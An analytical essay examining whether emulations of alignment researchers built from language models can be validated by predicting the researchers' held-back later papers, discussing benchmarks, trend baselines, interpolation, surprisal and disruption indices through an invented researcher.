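# Does predicting a researcher's next paper show that an emulation can be trusted on unprecedented alignment problems?

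## The test and the conclusion people want to draw from it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Its hardest problems concern systems more capable than the people overseeing them, where a mistake may be hard to notice and even harder to undo.

One proposal for speeding up alignment research is to copy its researchers. A developer collects a particular person's papers, posts and notes, gets a language model to produce what that person would produce, and sets the model to work on problems the person never reached. Such a model is called an emulated researcher, or emulation, and the person it imitates is the original. The method requires no brain scan. It relies on language models' ability to simulate characters, in this case a real scientist. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares language models to actors or authors in this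 respect.

In 2022, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, argued that this is worth trying because simulated researchers won't do any worse than the real ones would have done, and may do better since they can run faster than real time.

Safety is another motive for imitating humans. A model trained to get a high score may get it in ways nobody wanted, whereas a model trained to write what a particular human would write has a target about as trustworthy as that human. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think the arguments are mistaken. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Cole Wyeth draws the hopeful conclusion that we could run a faithful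 simulation of a human faster as technology advances, and so have justified trust in what amounts to a superhuman alignment researcher.

The claim that an emulation is "no worse than the researchers" holds only if it keeps doing what they would do. Anyone who wants to use one therefore needs to find out how faithful it is, and the researchers' later papers seem to provide ready-made answers to check it against.

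### Hiding the later papers

Suppose that Hanne Brandvik, an invented researcher, published thirty papers on catching language models in lies up to the end of 2024, and three more in 2025. A team sets the end of 2024 as the cutoff and builds an emulation of her from the thirty earlier papers, plus her talks and blog posts from the same years. The team then asks the emulation to predict what Brandvik works on next, what she tries and what she finds, and scores the answers against the three 2025 papers, which it held back. This is a holdout test, and the three held-back papers are its target papers. The rest of the argument assumes a clean cutoff, meaning that no trace of the target papers reached the model through training data, circulated drafts or a search tool.

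The team decides what counts as an answer. It might ask for a full abstract or for only part of the paper. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026) forecasts the literature a researcher's next paper will cite, and *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) forecasts collaborators and contributions, among other things. Multiple choice is the easiest format to score, and a real test of that kind exists.

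*MirrorMind* (2025) describes a system that builds a memory of one scientist from that scientist's publications. Its benchmark covers 200 randomly sampled authors with 30 to 60 publications each. Half the questions ask whether the author has worked on a given concept, and the other half give summaries of ten papers and ask which one the author wrote next. MirrorMind picked the right paper 49% of the time with one underlying language model and 52% with another. Random guessing would get 10%. Without the memory, the same models got 37% and 42%, so the memory added 10 to 12 percentage points.

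The gain is real but modest. Yet the paper calls the two halves of the benchmark together "a rigorous measure of cognitive fidelity" and treats the results as a step towards reproducing how a scientist thinks and reasons. The inference from picking someone's next paper out of a set of candidates to thinking the way they do needs examining.

### From mock interviews to replicas

The early attempts were conversations. In *I wanted to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky but he's busy*, the blogger lsusr had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, play Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field. Some readers were startled by how good it was. Lsusr then disclosed often generating several responses, rarely more than ten, and keeping the best, as well as reworking the prompts. Part of the judgement readers saw was therefore lsusr's. Whenever someone selects an emulation's output before sharing it,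 the result partly reflects that person's judgement.

Wentworth's 2022 post about research gave the example of prompting a model for a johnswentworth post from the year 2050. He recognised that such a post would be useful only if it contained something nobody has worked out yet, so the model would have to generalise far beyond the writing it learned from. If he instead spent the decades repeating himself, the prediction would be easy but worthless. He thought the idea was worth trying in an emergency, though he expected only limited help from it.

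Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the fullest treatment in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (January 2023). They suggest thinking of a language model as a predictor of the text people would find when collecting data from the world. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what probably follows in a document that opens that way. They advise choosing conditions under which the likely author is a capable human, and avoiding requests for the output of other AI systems, which may not be safe. The choice of condition can change the output considerably. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced an essay explaining that no single solution exists. When they labelled the same title a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it produced something that at least looked like an attempt at a solution.

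Hubinger and colleagues also considered asking a model for "what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050". The problem is that a model trained only on past text may respond with a present-day text that carries a future date. They suspected that the models of the time did this; GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when explicitly told not to. This matters for the holdout test because an emulation of Brandvik that did the same would write another 2024 paper and label it 2025.

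One remedy they propose is to train on documents in date order, so that the model always predicts what comes after everything it has seen. This turns the holdout test into a training method. In a footnote, they note that nearly all the gaps between the known text and the predicted text might be very short, which would make the skill less likely to transfer directly to long horizons. But they think that if a model can robustly predict a minute ahead, developers can probably extend that ability to longer horizons. The footnote discusses only how far ahead the model predicts, so it leaves open whether the same optimism applies to less familiar problems.

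Two months later a forum post, *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, gave a recipe that a hobbyist could follow. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the post's ideal was to upload its staff and run thousands of sped-up copies. The low-budget version was to collect everything a person ever wrote, fine-tune the smartest available language model on it (continue the model's training on that text), and repeat when a better model came out. The suggested uses were fairly modest, such as finding ways around a confinement measure or criticising a research roadmap. One commenter wanted to see how much the "emulation" and the living researcher differed in their answers. By 2025, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* claimed that replicas had become easy to make and asked why nobody was building teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers.

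Two people who had used such replicas found that they lacked insight. A commenter on that post, who often asks models to criticise drafts as Yudkowsky would, said the responses lack the extreme, unique insight that Yudkowsky himself often provides. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes replicas built from book-length prompts that list facts about a person, starting with those that best predict the person's behaviour. Turchin rated his own replica at 70% on facts, 20% on style and near zero on "brilliant insights". When he tested it by asking for an interesting tweet, most of its responses were banal.

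Better models have not obviously fixed this. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2026) reports that current models imitate him badly, despite the large amount of his writing available to them, and that their insights are shallow. He thinks GPT-3 modeled "Gwern" better in 2020 than the far more intelligent GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. He blames much of this on the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. He still thinks emulating one person is a good goal, provided the emulation keeps checking in with that person.

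These are informal verdicts, mostly by people judging copies of themselves, and nobody can judge neutrally whether a copy matches their own best work. Still, the verdicts agree, and they concern rare insights, which matter more than prose style to anyone who wants a thousand Yudkowskys. Because they are rare, an emulation could lack these insights entirely and still do well at predicting a year of ordinary follow-up papers.

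### An emulation can be faithful and wrong

Turchin and Sitelew point out that tests of quality and novelty can show that an insight is genuine, but not that it is "my" insight. Resemblance to the person therefore has to be measured separately from quality.

Fidelity is how closely the emulation's output matches what the original researcher would have produced, whether or not that output is right. Capability is how good the output is as research, regardless of whom it resembles. Correctness is narrower than capability. It is only whether the claims are true, and skilled researchers often publish ingenious papers with false conclusions.

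Brandvik's work on lie detection is an example. Her lie detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and labels each statement honest or dishonest. In paper after paper, she makes the mistake of splitting sentences at random into training and test data, so rewordings of the same statement end up in both and the probe can score well by memorizing. One of the hidden 2025 papers reports 96% accuracy, but the true figure is 61% on topics absent from the training data.

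The team then asks the emulation to predict her next paper. It proposes the same probe, splits the data the same way and forecasts about 96%. Its fidelity is almost perfect and its design is as skilled as hers, but the headline claim is false, and a lab that relied on this detector would miss many lies. A second model, built with no data about Brandvik, keeps the rewordings together and arrives at 61%. That figure is correct, but the second model scores worse on the holdout test because the figure doesn't match Brandvik's paper.

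AI can also be capable at research without resembling any particular researcher. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods and data to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not improve the results. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the humans had to produce one-shot methods and each of the ten failures had benchmarks that measured progress.

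Even so, the result changes what an emulation would be for. A lab may no longer need a copy of anyone for problems whose solutions can be clearly scored. The remaining reason to want a copy of Brandvik is trust in her judgement on questions that have no score. The copy would need to match her judgement on those questions, where a match is hardest to check.

### The inference, premise by premise

Someone who watches Brandvik's emulation pass, and then wants to hand it a problem no one has met, is reasoning roughly like this:

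1. Given only the original's work up to the cutoff, the emulation predicted the target papers well. (Disappointed users of replicas attack this premise: on their experience, the predictions will be good on topic and style and poor on ideas.)
2. It could not have done so by continuing a trend or by exploiting the scoring, so it must have captured how the original does research. (Sceptics about the measurement attack this one.)
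3. What it captured is what the original would also bring to a problem nobody has met. (The attack here comes from those who think such a problem changes the researcher, who would pick up new concepts, argue with colleagues and abandon old methods.)
4. The emulation's match with the original survives the move to that problem. (Sceptics about generalisation attack this one, and Wentworth's worry about the 2050 post belongs here.)
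5. Therefore it will be faithful on problems nobody has met.

Defenders of the inference have a reasonable reply to the case against premise 4. That case assumes that a problem nobody has met differs from the problems in the target papers in some way that would break the match. But each of Brandvik's 2025 papers dealt with a problem that was unsolved at the end of 2024, and the emulation still predicted the papers. Defenders can therefore ask why the next unsolved problem should be any different.

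The best reply is that "unsolved" covers both problems that resemble earlier ones and problems that are new in kind. Brandvik's 2025 papers address the first sort, since they still use the probes, labelled statements and accuracy figures that are common in her earlier work. A problem is new in kind if its concepts, standards of success or sources of feedback are missing from the record. For example, the question might be how to tell whether a system much smarter than Brandvik is being honest when nobody can label its statements. There is then no accuracy figure to aim at, and none of the thirty papers shows what she does without one.

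Defenders can also argue that the AI systems worth fearing are those that generalise far beyond their training. If models learn to do that, emulations can use the same skill, and if they never do, there is less to fear. The claim about emulations seems hasty to me, because a model that generalises well may solve a new problem differently from how Brandvik would, and premise 4 is about how Brandvik would solve it.

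Even if the conclusion is true, it means only that the emulation is faithful to Brandvik. Acting on the emulation's answer also requires believing that Brandvik's own answer would have been good enough, and her record with data splits gives little reason to believe that. The second of the four premises is the easiest to start checking, by running a forecaster with no model of Brandvik on the same three papers and seeing how close it comes.

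## How much of the score comes from continuing a trend

The trend baseline is the score of a forecaster that has no model of Brandvik and only extends trends in the field or in her publication record. Her emulation's score is evidence that it captures how she works only where it exceeds this baseline.

The baseline can be high. In MirrorMind's next-paper test, the language models earned most of their score without any memory of the scientist.

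One reason to expect a high baseline is that follow-on work, meaning later papers that continue the questions, methods or collaborations of earlier ones, looks like interpolation. If Brandvik has tested her probe on small and large models, a paper on medium-sized models fills an obvious gap, and the team learns nothing about harder cases from predicting it. The reply, also used to defend premise 4, is that every paper contains something absent from the record, and that even here nobody knew beforehand how the probe would do on medium-sized models.

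"Interpolation" has an exact geometric meaning, which makes it look as though a measurement could settle the dispute.

### Inside and outside the data

We can treat each paper as a point, with one coordinate for each measurable feature, such as the number of models it tests or the size of its dataset. The convex hull of the earlier papers' points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are never negative and add up to one. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. Predicting a new point inside the hull is interpolation.

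*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that language models that generate scientific data will fail catastrophically on tasks outside the hull, and argues that further training just makes the hull bigger. If that were right, an emulation could only fill gaps in Brandvik's record.

But *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that almost nothing falls inside the hull. A point lies outside if it goes further in some direction than every earlier point. A line has only two directions to check, but a space with hundreds of coordinates has so many that a new point nearly always goes furthest in one of them. Even a routine paper is outside the hull if it tests one more model than any of Brandvik's earlier papers.

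Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about how much data it would take for new points to fall inside the hull of earlier ones. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, and d is large, a new point almost surely lands inside the hull when there are more than 2^(d/2)/d earlier points, and almost surely outside when there are fewer. At 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. They found the same pattern in real images, using a neural network that turns each image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents it. With only ten of those numbers, at least 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With thirty, between 0 and 14% did, depending on the dataset. Image classifiers still work well, so the researchers conclude that being inside or outside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will perform.

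Brandvik's case is more extreme because her thirty papers span at most 29 dimensions, while a text embedding usually has hundreds. Her next paper will almost certainly lie outside both the hull and the flat 29-dimensional space that contains the earlier papers. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) reserves "extrapolation" for predictions that go past the data in directions the data already span, and calls predictions outside that space hyperpolation. By this definition, even Brandvik's most routine sequel would be hyperpolation, so the label cannot distinguish routine papers from bold ones.

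A good objection to this is that the hundreds of coordinates are mostly redundant. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the 128 numbers in an image classifier's last hidden layer and found that eight, or even four, were enough to keep its accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images did lie inside the hull, so the same image can be inside or outside depending on the space used. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training examples was a better guide than hull membership to whether the classifier got an image right.

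Closeness is a more useful measure for the team too, but only while Brandvik keeps producing papers by the same rule. If her rule is to take the newest open model, add a dataset and rerun the probe, her next paper will be easy to predict even if it uses a model that did not exist in 2024. But if she discovers the flaw in her data splits and repeats an old experiment with the rewordings kept together, the new paper will closely match an earlier one on almost every feature. The probe's accuracy, however, will drop from 96% to 61%, and a forecaster that continues her old practice will get the main finding wrong.

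Ord gives an example of how far a rule can extend a prediction. The heights of some points along a line follow the odd-looking curve cos(√(x² + 400)). Replacing the 400 with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a circular ripple like one on a pond. Someone who spots this can predict heights across the whole plane from a single slice. But infinitely many other surfaces share that slice, and the reason to choose the ripple is that it is simpler than the slice itself. Brandvik's thirty papers are also a slice, because they all use labelled statements. A forecaster could fit all thirty and still be wrong about what she would do without labels.

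### Careers that a random walk can imitate

In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They linked two papers by the same physicist if the papers shared a reference, and treated tightly linked clusters as topics. For half of the physicists, over 70% of their papers fell within their three largest topics.

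They then tried to reproduce these careers with a random walk. The simulated physicist starts from a real physicist's first paper and moves at random to related papers in the journals' archive. At each step, the simulated physicist has some probability of returning to an earlier paper and continuing from there, and some probability of jumping a little further away. With the probability of returning set at 0.6, the simulated physicist worked on about 1.8 topics a year, as real physicists did. *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution* (2017) also uses a random walk to reproduce how scientists' interests change, and reports a high degree of regularity.

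A random walk can reproduce the general shape of careers, though it cannot predict what Brandvik will publish next. It stays on a few topics, and returns to one after a gap, without any model of the person. An emulation therefore needs little to look lifelike, and the team should give it no credit for these patterns.

Zeng and colleagues found that physicists now switch topics between one paper and the next more often than earlier generations did, although the number of topics in a career has hardly changed. A forecaster that always predicts the topic of the last paper would therefore be too weak a baseline. A fairer baseline would divide its probability among all the topics in Brandvik's record.

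Extrapolating the field as a whole is harder. Ajith and colleagues sorted recent AI papers into 202 topics and tried to predict how each topic's share would change from one year to the next. A straight line fitted to the monthly counts explained about 15% of the variation in those changes for single topics and about 19% for pairs of topics. A language model can forecast the field better. One baseline in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) summarizes the earlier literature in about eight sentences and forecasts from that summary. But a forecast that broad may match a later paper without predicting its specific idea.

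### What the reference list gives away

PreScience, the benchmark that Ajith and colleagues built from 98,000 AI papers, includes a task much closer to the holdout test. A model receives the titles and abstracts of a paper's key references, usually two or three earlier works central to it, and has to write the citing paper's title and abstract.

Another language model scores the result from 1 to 10 on a scale called LACER. To calibrate the scale, the researchers used a related key reference as an example of a 1 and a paraphrase of the real abstract as an example of a 10. GPT-5 wrote the examples in between, changing one aspect at a time, such as the method or the type of contribution. The scoring model receives five of these sets of examples before scoring. Its rankings agreed with those of human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

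| What the judge scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| A random key reference, copied | 4.31 |
| GPT-5 with the key references | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with the key references and the authors' earlier papers | 5.72 |
| GPT-5 as an agent that could also search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

GPT-5 scored 5.64 out of 10, but submitting one of the references unchanged scores 4.31 and takes no forecasting. Paraphrasing the real paper scores 10, so GPT-5 covered 1.33 of the 5.69 points between copying a reference and paraphrasing the answer, or a little under a quarter.

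Adding the authors' earlier papers raised the score by only another 0.08. Ajith and colleagues call this a reliable improvement, though the margin of error on each score is 0.06. The model was given at most three recent papers per author and fifteen in all, so the small gain doesn't show that knowing the person adds almost nothing. An emulation trained on everything Brandvik has written might gain more.

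The other reason the gain is so small is that the references already revealed much of the project. One target paper in the benchmark looks for a direction in a language model's internal activity that marks a question as unanswerable. Its key references include a study of how models represent true and false statements internally, work on whether models know what they don't know, and several question-answering datasets. A reader could guess most of the project from that list. The GPT-5 agent proposed finding "answerability directions" with simple probes, and scored 9. The list doesn't explain the whole score, since the older GPT-4o had the same references and scored 4. Still, the list wasn't available until the researchers had chosen their project.

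Longer reference lists reveal more about a paper. On a sample of the papers, GPT-5 scored 5.62 with about three key references, 6.45 with a different selection of about ten, and 6.89 with all 35 or so. Predicting the references themselves is much harder. Methods that knew only the authors, and had as many guesses as the paper had key references, got at most about 7% of their guesses right. A test that supplies the references therefore skips one of the hardest parts of predicting a paper.

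*ResearchTown* (2024), a simulator of a research community, supports the same conclusion. It had GPT-4o-mini reconstruct 1,000 machine-learning papers and measured how similar each attempt was to the real paper, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average score was 46.1 with no information about the paper's authors or references, 55.2 with the authors alone, 65.3 with the cited papers alone, and 67.5 with both.

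Emulations are meant for hard papers, and adding the authors seems to help much more on the hardest third, raising the score from 56.0 to 60.9. But part of that gain is probably an effect of how the simulator's makers sorted the papers. They counted a paper as hard if the attempt from cited papers alone had scored badly. Some of those attempts were unlucky, so almost any second attempt would have done better on average. The easiest third shows the reverse effect, with the score falling slightly from 74.4 to 73.8 when the authors were added.

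*ResearchTown* also reports that its simulator, when it used authors only, scored 49.0 with one author, barely above its score with no information, and 52.7 with two. This matters for emulating a single person because papers come from teams. If Brandvik writes with four colleagues, some of what her emulation must predict came from them.

### What one person's record adds

A test of how well a person's own record predicts their next project must withhold everything about that project, as *MUSES* does. Pandey and colleagues assembled 1.04 million cases across many fields, each pairing a researcher's earlier papers with the next paper they led. A retrieval method is given only the earlier papers and ranks 2.33 million candidates by how likely the next paper is to cite them. The main score excludes works the researcher had cited before, so a method can't do well by repeating old reference lists.

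In the main comparison, methods that used the researcher's history placed at least one newly cited work in their top 100 in 30 to 37% of cases, compared with 5% for ranking candidates by popularity. Success on this measure is far from predicting the reference list. One typical method succeeded in 32% of cases but found an average of only 9% of the newly cited works per case.

That advantage could still come from knowing the researcher's subfield. To check, Pandey and colleagues replaced each researcher's history with those of three others who had the most similar publications, a similar number of papers and, where possible, the same field. The success rate fell by 25 to 30 percentage points, to about 5%, which is no better than popularity. On a measure that also rewards ranking the right works higher, the researcher's own history scored 6.3 to 6.9 times as high as the substitutes.

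This is the best evidence so far that there is something personal to capture, but two details weaken it as evidence about how people think. First, the substitutes had never written a paper with the original researcher, so the comparison leaves out close collaborators, whose histories might have done much better. Second, one of the successful methods was BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and has no model of anyone's judgement. Given the titles and abstracts of a researcher's recent papers, it found a newly cited work in 30% of cases. Much of the personal signal could therefore come from each researcher working in a very narrow niche and using its vocabulary.

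The signal is also weaker for work less familiar to the researcher. One method succeeded in 37.4% of cases when any citation counted, in 32.3% when the work had to be new to the researcher, and in 29.0% when it also had to be new to recent coauthors. Its lead over the substitute histories shrank from 31 points to 27 and then 24. Part of the drop in the success rate occurs because stricter rules leave fewer works to find. But when Pandey and colleagues corrected for this, excluding the researcher's own earlier citations still lowered it by about three points.

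Pooling the top 100 from each of 24 methods still left 36% of cases with no newly cited work in any list. The figure was 58% when counting only works whose ideas, framing or methods the next paper built on. Those cases also had far fewer works to find, so the higher figure may not mean that the most important influences are the hardest to predict. Results may be worse than average in computer science. For previously uncited works that authors said had shaped their paper, one method succeeded in 30% of cases overall and 16% in computer science and mathematics. The 16% comes from only 44 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to 27%.

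Researchers' earlier papers add almost nothing to the score in PreScience but multiply the ranking score in *MUSES* by more than six. This is because PreScience's models already had the next paper's key references, which the researchers had picked because of their interests and training, so the history had little left to add. The methods in *MUSES* started with only the history. Information about the project helps more than information about the researcher. When Pandey and colleagues gave one of the *MUSES* methods the next paper's title, its success rate on newly cited works rose from 32 to 54%, and adding the abstract raised it to 65%.

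In PreScience, every method had a success rate near zero at predicting first-time collaborators, and the methods struggled with references that a paper's authors had never cited before. So a researcher's record does contain information specific to that person, but it is less useful for prediction when they turn to unfamiliar people and literature. A new kind of problem would probably require Brandvik to do both.

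### A year of predictions built on predictions

A holdout test scores the next few papers, but a lab that uses an emulation for years will have it build on its own work. Ajith and colleagues tried something similar with forecasters that didn't model any particular person. They started from the literature as of the end of September 2024 and simulated the next twelve months day by day. For each new paper, simple methods chose a team and the earlier papers it would build on, and GPT-5 wrote the title and abstract. They then added the paper to the literature so that later ones could build on it.

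The simulated papers were less diverse than real papers from the same months. Their novelty fell over the year when compared with everything written so far, including other simulated papers, but fell little when compared only with the literature from before the simulation. This means they were growing more alike, not closer to the old work. The simulated teams and reference choices were more varied than real ones, so the sameness seems to have come from the text GPT-5 wrote.

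An emulation of Brandvik might avoid this, since the point of copying a particular person is partly to get something other than the model's usual output. But we can't tell from the three papers from 2025 whether it does, because the problem appears only once the emulation builds on its own papers.

### Splitting one score

This example of the subtraction uses invented numbers. The team has each forecaster write abstracts for Brandvik's three 2025 papers and scores them from 0 (no closer to the real abstract than a random paper in the field) to 100 (a paraphrase of the real abstract). Every forecaster uses the same underlying language model, and none sees the papers' references. The emulation averages 60.

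The team then gives the plain model a summary of the lie-detection literature up to the end of 2024 that doesn't mention Brandvik, and the model's predictions average 30. The team also builds emulations of three other lie-detection researchers with similar records and asks each for its next papers. Their predictions average 42 when scored against Brandvik's abstracts. So 30 of the 60 points come from the field's trend, 12 more come from emulating any researcher in her area, and the remaining 18 come from emulating Brandvik in particular.

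Even those 18 points may not reflect how she thinks. Suppose the team shows the plain model her last three abstracts, asks for the obvious follow-up papers, and it averages 54. This is also a trend baseline, because it continues her publication record without modeling her, but it is much stronger than the first. It leaves 6 points that might come from something deeper in the emulation. The success of word matching in *MUSES* suggests that simple continuation will often account for a large share of the points.

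The split also depends on what information the forecasters are given. If the team had given them all the references of the 2025 papers, every score would probably have risen and the gaps between them would have narrowed, much as they did in PreScience. A small personal share in a test with references would therefore not prove that the emulation had failed to capture how Brandvik works, and a large share in a test without them might only mean that it had identified her niche.

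Finally, three papers is a very small sample. Suppose the emulation beat the average of the three matched researchers by 35 points on the first paper and 20 on the second, and lost by 1 on the third. The average lead is 18, but the results vary so much between papers that a 95% confidence interval runs from about −27 to 63, so the team cannot be sure that the lead is real. With a hundred papers and the same variation, the interval would be about 14 to 22, but Brandvik would need decades to write them. The team could pool results from emulations of many researchers, as the large benchmarks do, and learn whether its method of building emulations tends to work, but it would still know little about this particular emulation. Alternatively, it could get more information from each paper by choosing targets that the trend forecasters get badly wrong.

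## Choosing surprising or disruptive later work as the target

A more informative target would be a paper that breaks with Brandvik's record. Suppose one of her 2025 papers had instead been a correction. A statistician joins her group, notices the flaw in how she splits her data, and persuades her to rerun an old experiment with the flaw fixed. The probe's accuracy falls from 96% to 61%, and Brandvik publishes the correction. The team would learn more if the emulation predicted this paper than if it predicted several routine sequels.

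The team needs a rule for finding surprising or disruptive papers, or it will just pick the ones that look bold. It could choose papers that a trend forecaster rated improbable, papers whose text differs greatly from that of the earlier papers, or papers that changed what later researchers cite.

### Papers a trend forecaster did not expect

Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome was. It equals −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability a forecaster gave the outcome beforehand. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

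Suppose the trend forecaster gives a 1/64 probability that Brandvik's next paper will report a much lower accuracy than her earlier ones, and the emulation gives 1/8. If she then publishes this correction, its surprisal is 6 bits for the trend forecaster and 3 bits for the emulation. The paper is a good target because its surprisal is high for the trend forecaster. The emulation earns credit because the surprisal is lower for it, even though it also gave the correction a low probability.

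The same scoring penalizes an emulation that always predicts a dramatic reversal. If it gives a reversal a probability of 7/8 every time, it beats the trend forecaster by about 5.8 bits when one happens. But it loses by about 3 bits on every routine paper, so two routine papers more than cancel the gain. The team should therefore score some ordinary papers along with the surprising ones, because a test made up only of reversals would reward an emulation that always predicts them.

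A language model can also compute the surprisal of a whole abstract by adding up the surprisal of each word given the words before it. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) used a closely related measure, perplexity, on more than two million papers published just after the training cutoffs of five open language models. The models' scores largely agreed. Perplexity was higher than average for papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs, and higher for papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising than for those it called unsurprising. Swapping words for synonyms changed the scores little, so the measure seems to capture more than phrasing.

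Zhang and Evans found that the most perplexing papers were overrepresented among both the most celebrated work and the most discounted, so high perplexity doesn't mean that a paper is good. This isn't a problem for a test of fidelity, because a faithful emulation of Brandvik should predict her dead ends as well as her successes.

The bigger problem is that these models measure surprise relative to science in general. An abstract about an obscure protein may be improbable even if its author has already written thirty like it. The team needs a forecaster that is given Brandvik's record, such as the plain model given her last three abstracts. The team should also have it predict specific choices and results, such as which data she uses and whether the probe still works, because the probability of a whole abstract depends partly on her wording.

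Choosing the papers that the trend forecaster got most wrong biases the comparison against it, because it will have been merely unlucky on some of them. *ResearchTown* introduced a similar bias by sorting papers by difficulty. Using one trend forecaster to choose the papers and a separate one as the baseline solves this problem.

### Papers far from the earlier ones

Embedding distance takes less computation because it needs no forecast. The team measures the angle between the new paper's embedding and the average embedding of the earlier papers. *Science Utopia* (2026), a simulation of a research community, uses the formula 1 − cos(p, a), where p is the new paper's embedding and a is the average embedding of the author's work over the previous four years. The result is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

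Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three, which measure how much a paper concerns probes, datasets and game theory. If Brandvik's earlier work averages (4, 3, 0) and her new paper is (3, 4, 0), the cosine is (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96, so the distance is 0.04. A pure game theory paper at (0, 0, 5) would have a distance of 1.

This distance measures a change of subject, but researchers can change their minds without changing the subject. Brandvik's correction repeats an old experiment, so its distance would be close to zero. If she lent her usual probe to a friend who studies medical records, the distance would be large, even though she would have done nothing new.

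Choosing targets by distance also tends to select weaker work. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work. The team wants to know whether the emulation has Brandvik's judgement, and the papers furthest from her field may be those where her judgement was least useful. The team can use distance to find papers worth a closer look, but shouldn't use it to choose the targets.

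### Papers that displaced what came before

The disruption index, or CD index, uses citations to estimate whether a paper replaced earlier work or built on it. It sorts later papers into three counts:

- n_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

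The index is CD = (n_i − n_j)/(n_i + n_j + n_k), which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 later papers cite Brandvik's paper but nothing from its reference list, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the older work. Her score is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 20) = 0.4. The idea is that if people cite her paper and stop citing the work it was based on, her paper has probably made that work less relevant.

The index became famous in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied it to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They concluded in *Nature* that both had become much less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. The dispute that followed exposed several faults in the index.

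One problem is that a paper with no references gets a perfect score of 1 from a single citation, because n_j and n_k are zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original analysis. A software bug had left them out of its published charts. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references and a score of 1, and found that 93 had references the database had failed to record.

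*Nature* published the critique and a reply in August 2026. In the reply's preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) report that the decline remains large under the critics' own statistical model. They add that a fifth of the works they could check in the critics' main dataset were not research. The dataset included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing. They also point out that some foundational papers really have no references, including the 1935 paper that introduced the puzzle of quantum entanglement.

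The two sides still disagree about how much of the decline is real. The critics' paper is cautiously titled "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", but VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. Whichever side is right, the team only needs to know whether the index can identify individual disruptive papers, and the dispute gives little reason to think it can. Park and colleagues found that Nobel-winning papers score higher on average, at 0.131 compared with 0.040 for all papers. But Brandvik's paper scores 0.4, about three times the Nobel average, and that doesn't show it is three times as revolutionary.

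Another fault is that the score depends on the length of a paper's reference list. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) found that the average score drops steeply as the list grows, turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then stays near zero. Suppose Brandvik had added ten standard references to the same paper. If 25 of the 60 papers that cited hers but none of its original references also cite one of the additions, n_i falls to 35 and n_j rises to 45. If the new references are popular, n_k might rise to 220. Her score would then be (35 − 45)/300, or about −0.03, although her research hasn't changed.

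This fault can reverse a conclusion. An influential 2019 study used the index to argue that small teams disrupt science more than large ones, but Huang and Xie found the opposite when they equalised the lengths of the reference lists across team sizes. They propose calculating the index against one reference at a time and averaging the results, which distinguishes prizewinning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones more consistently. But *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that several versions of the index are equally defensible and may give different results. A team that tried several could end up choosing the one that favours its emulation.

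A paper can also get a high disruption score from only a few later papers. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, note that a paper with three relevant later papers can score 0.33 if two cite it without citing its references and one cites both. In data from a recent study that used the index, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5% and 56%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect local citation habits, such as citing national work instead of international work.

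Even a perfect measure would come too late for the team. *Synergy, not size* (2025) uses a five-year citation window because shorter windows give less stable results, so Brandvik's 2025 papers would not have reliable scores until 2030.

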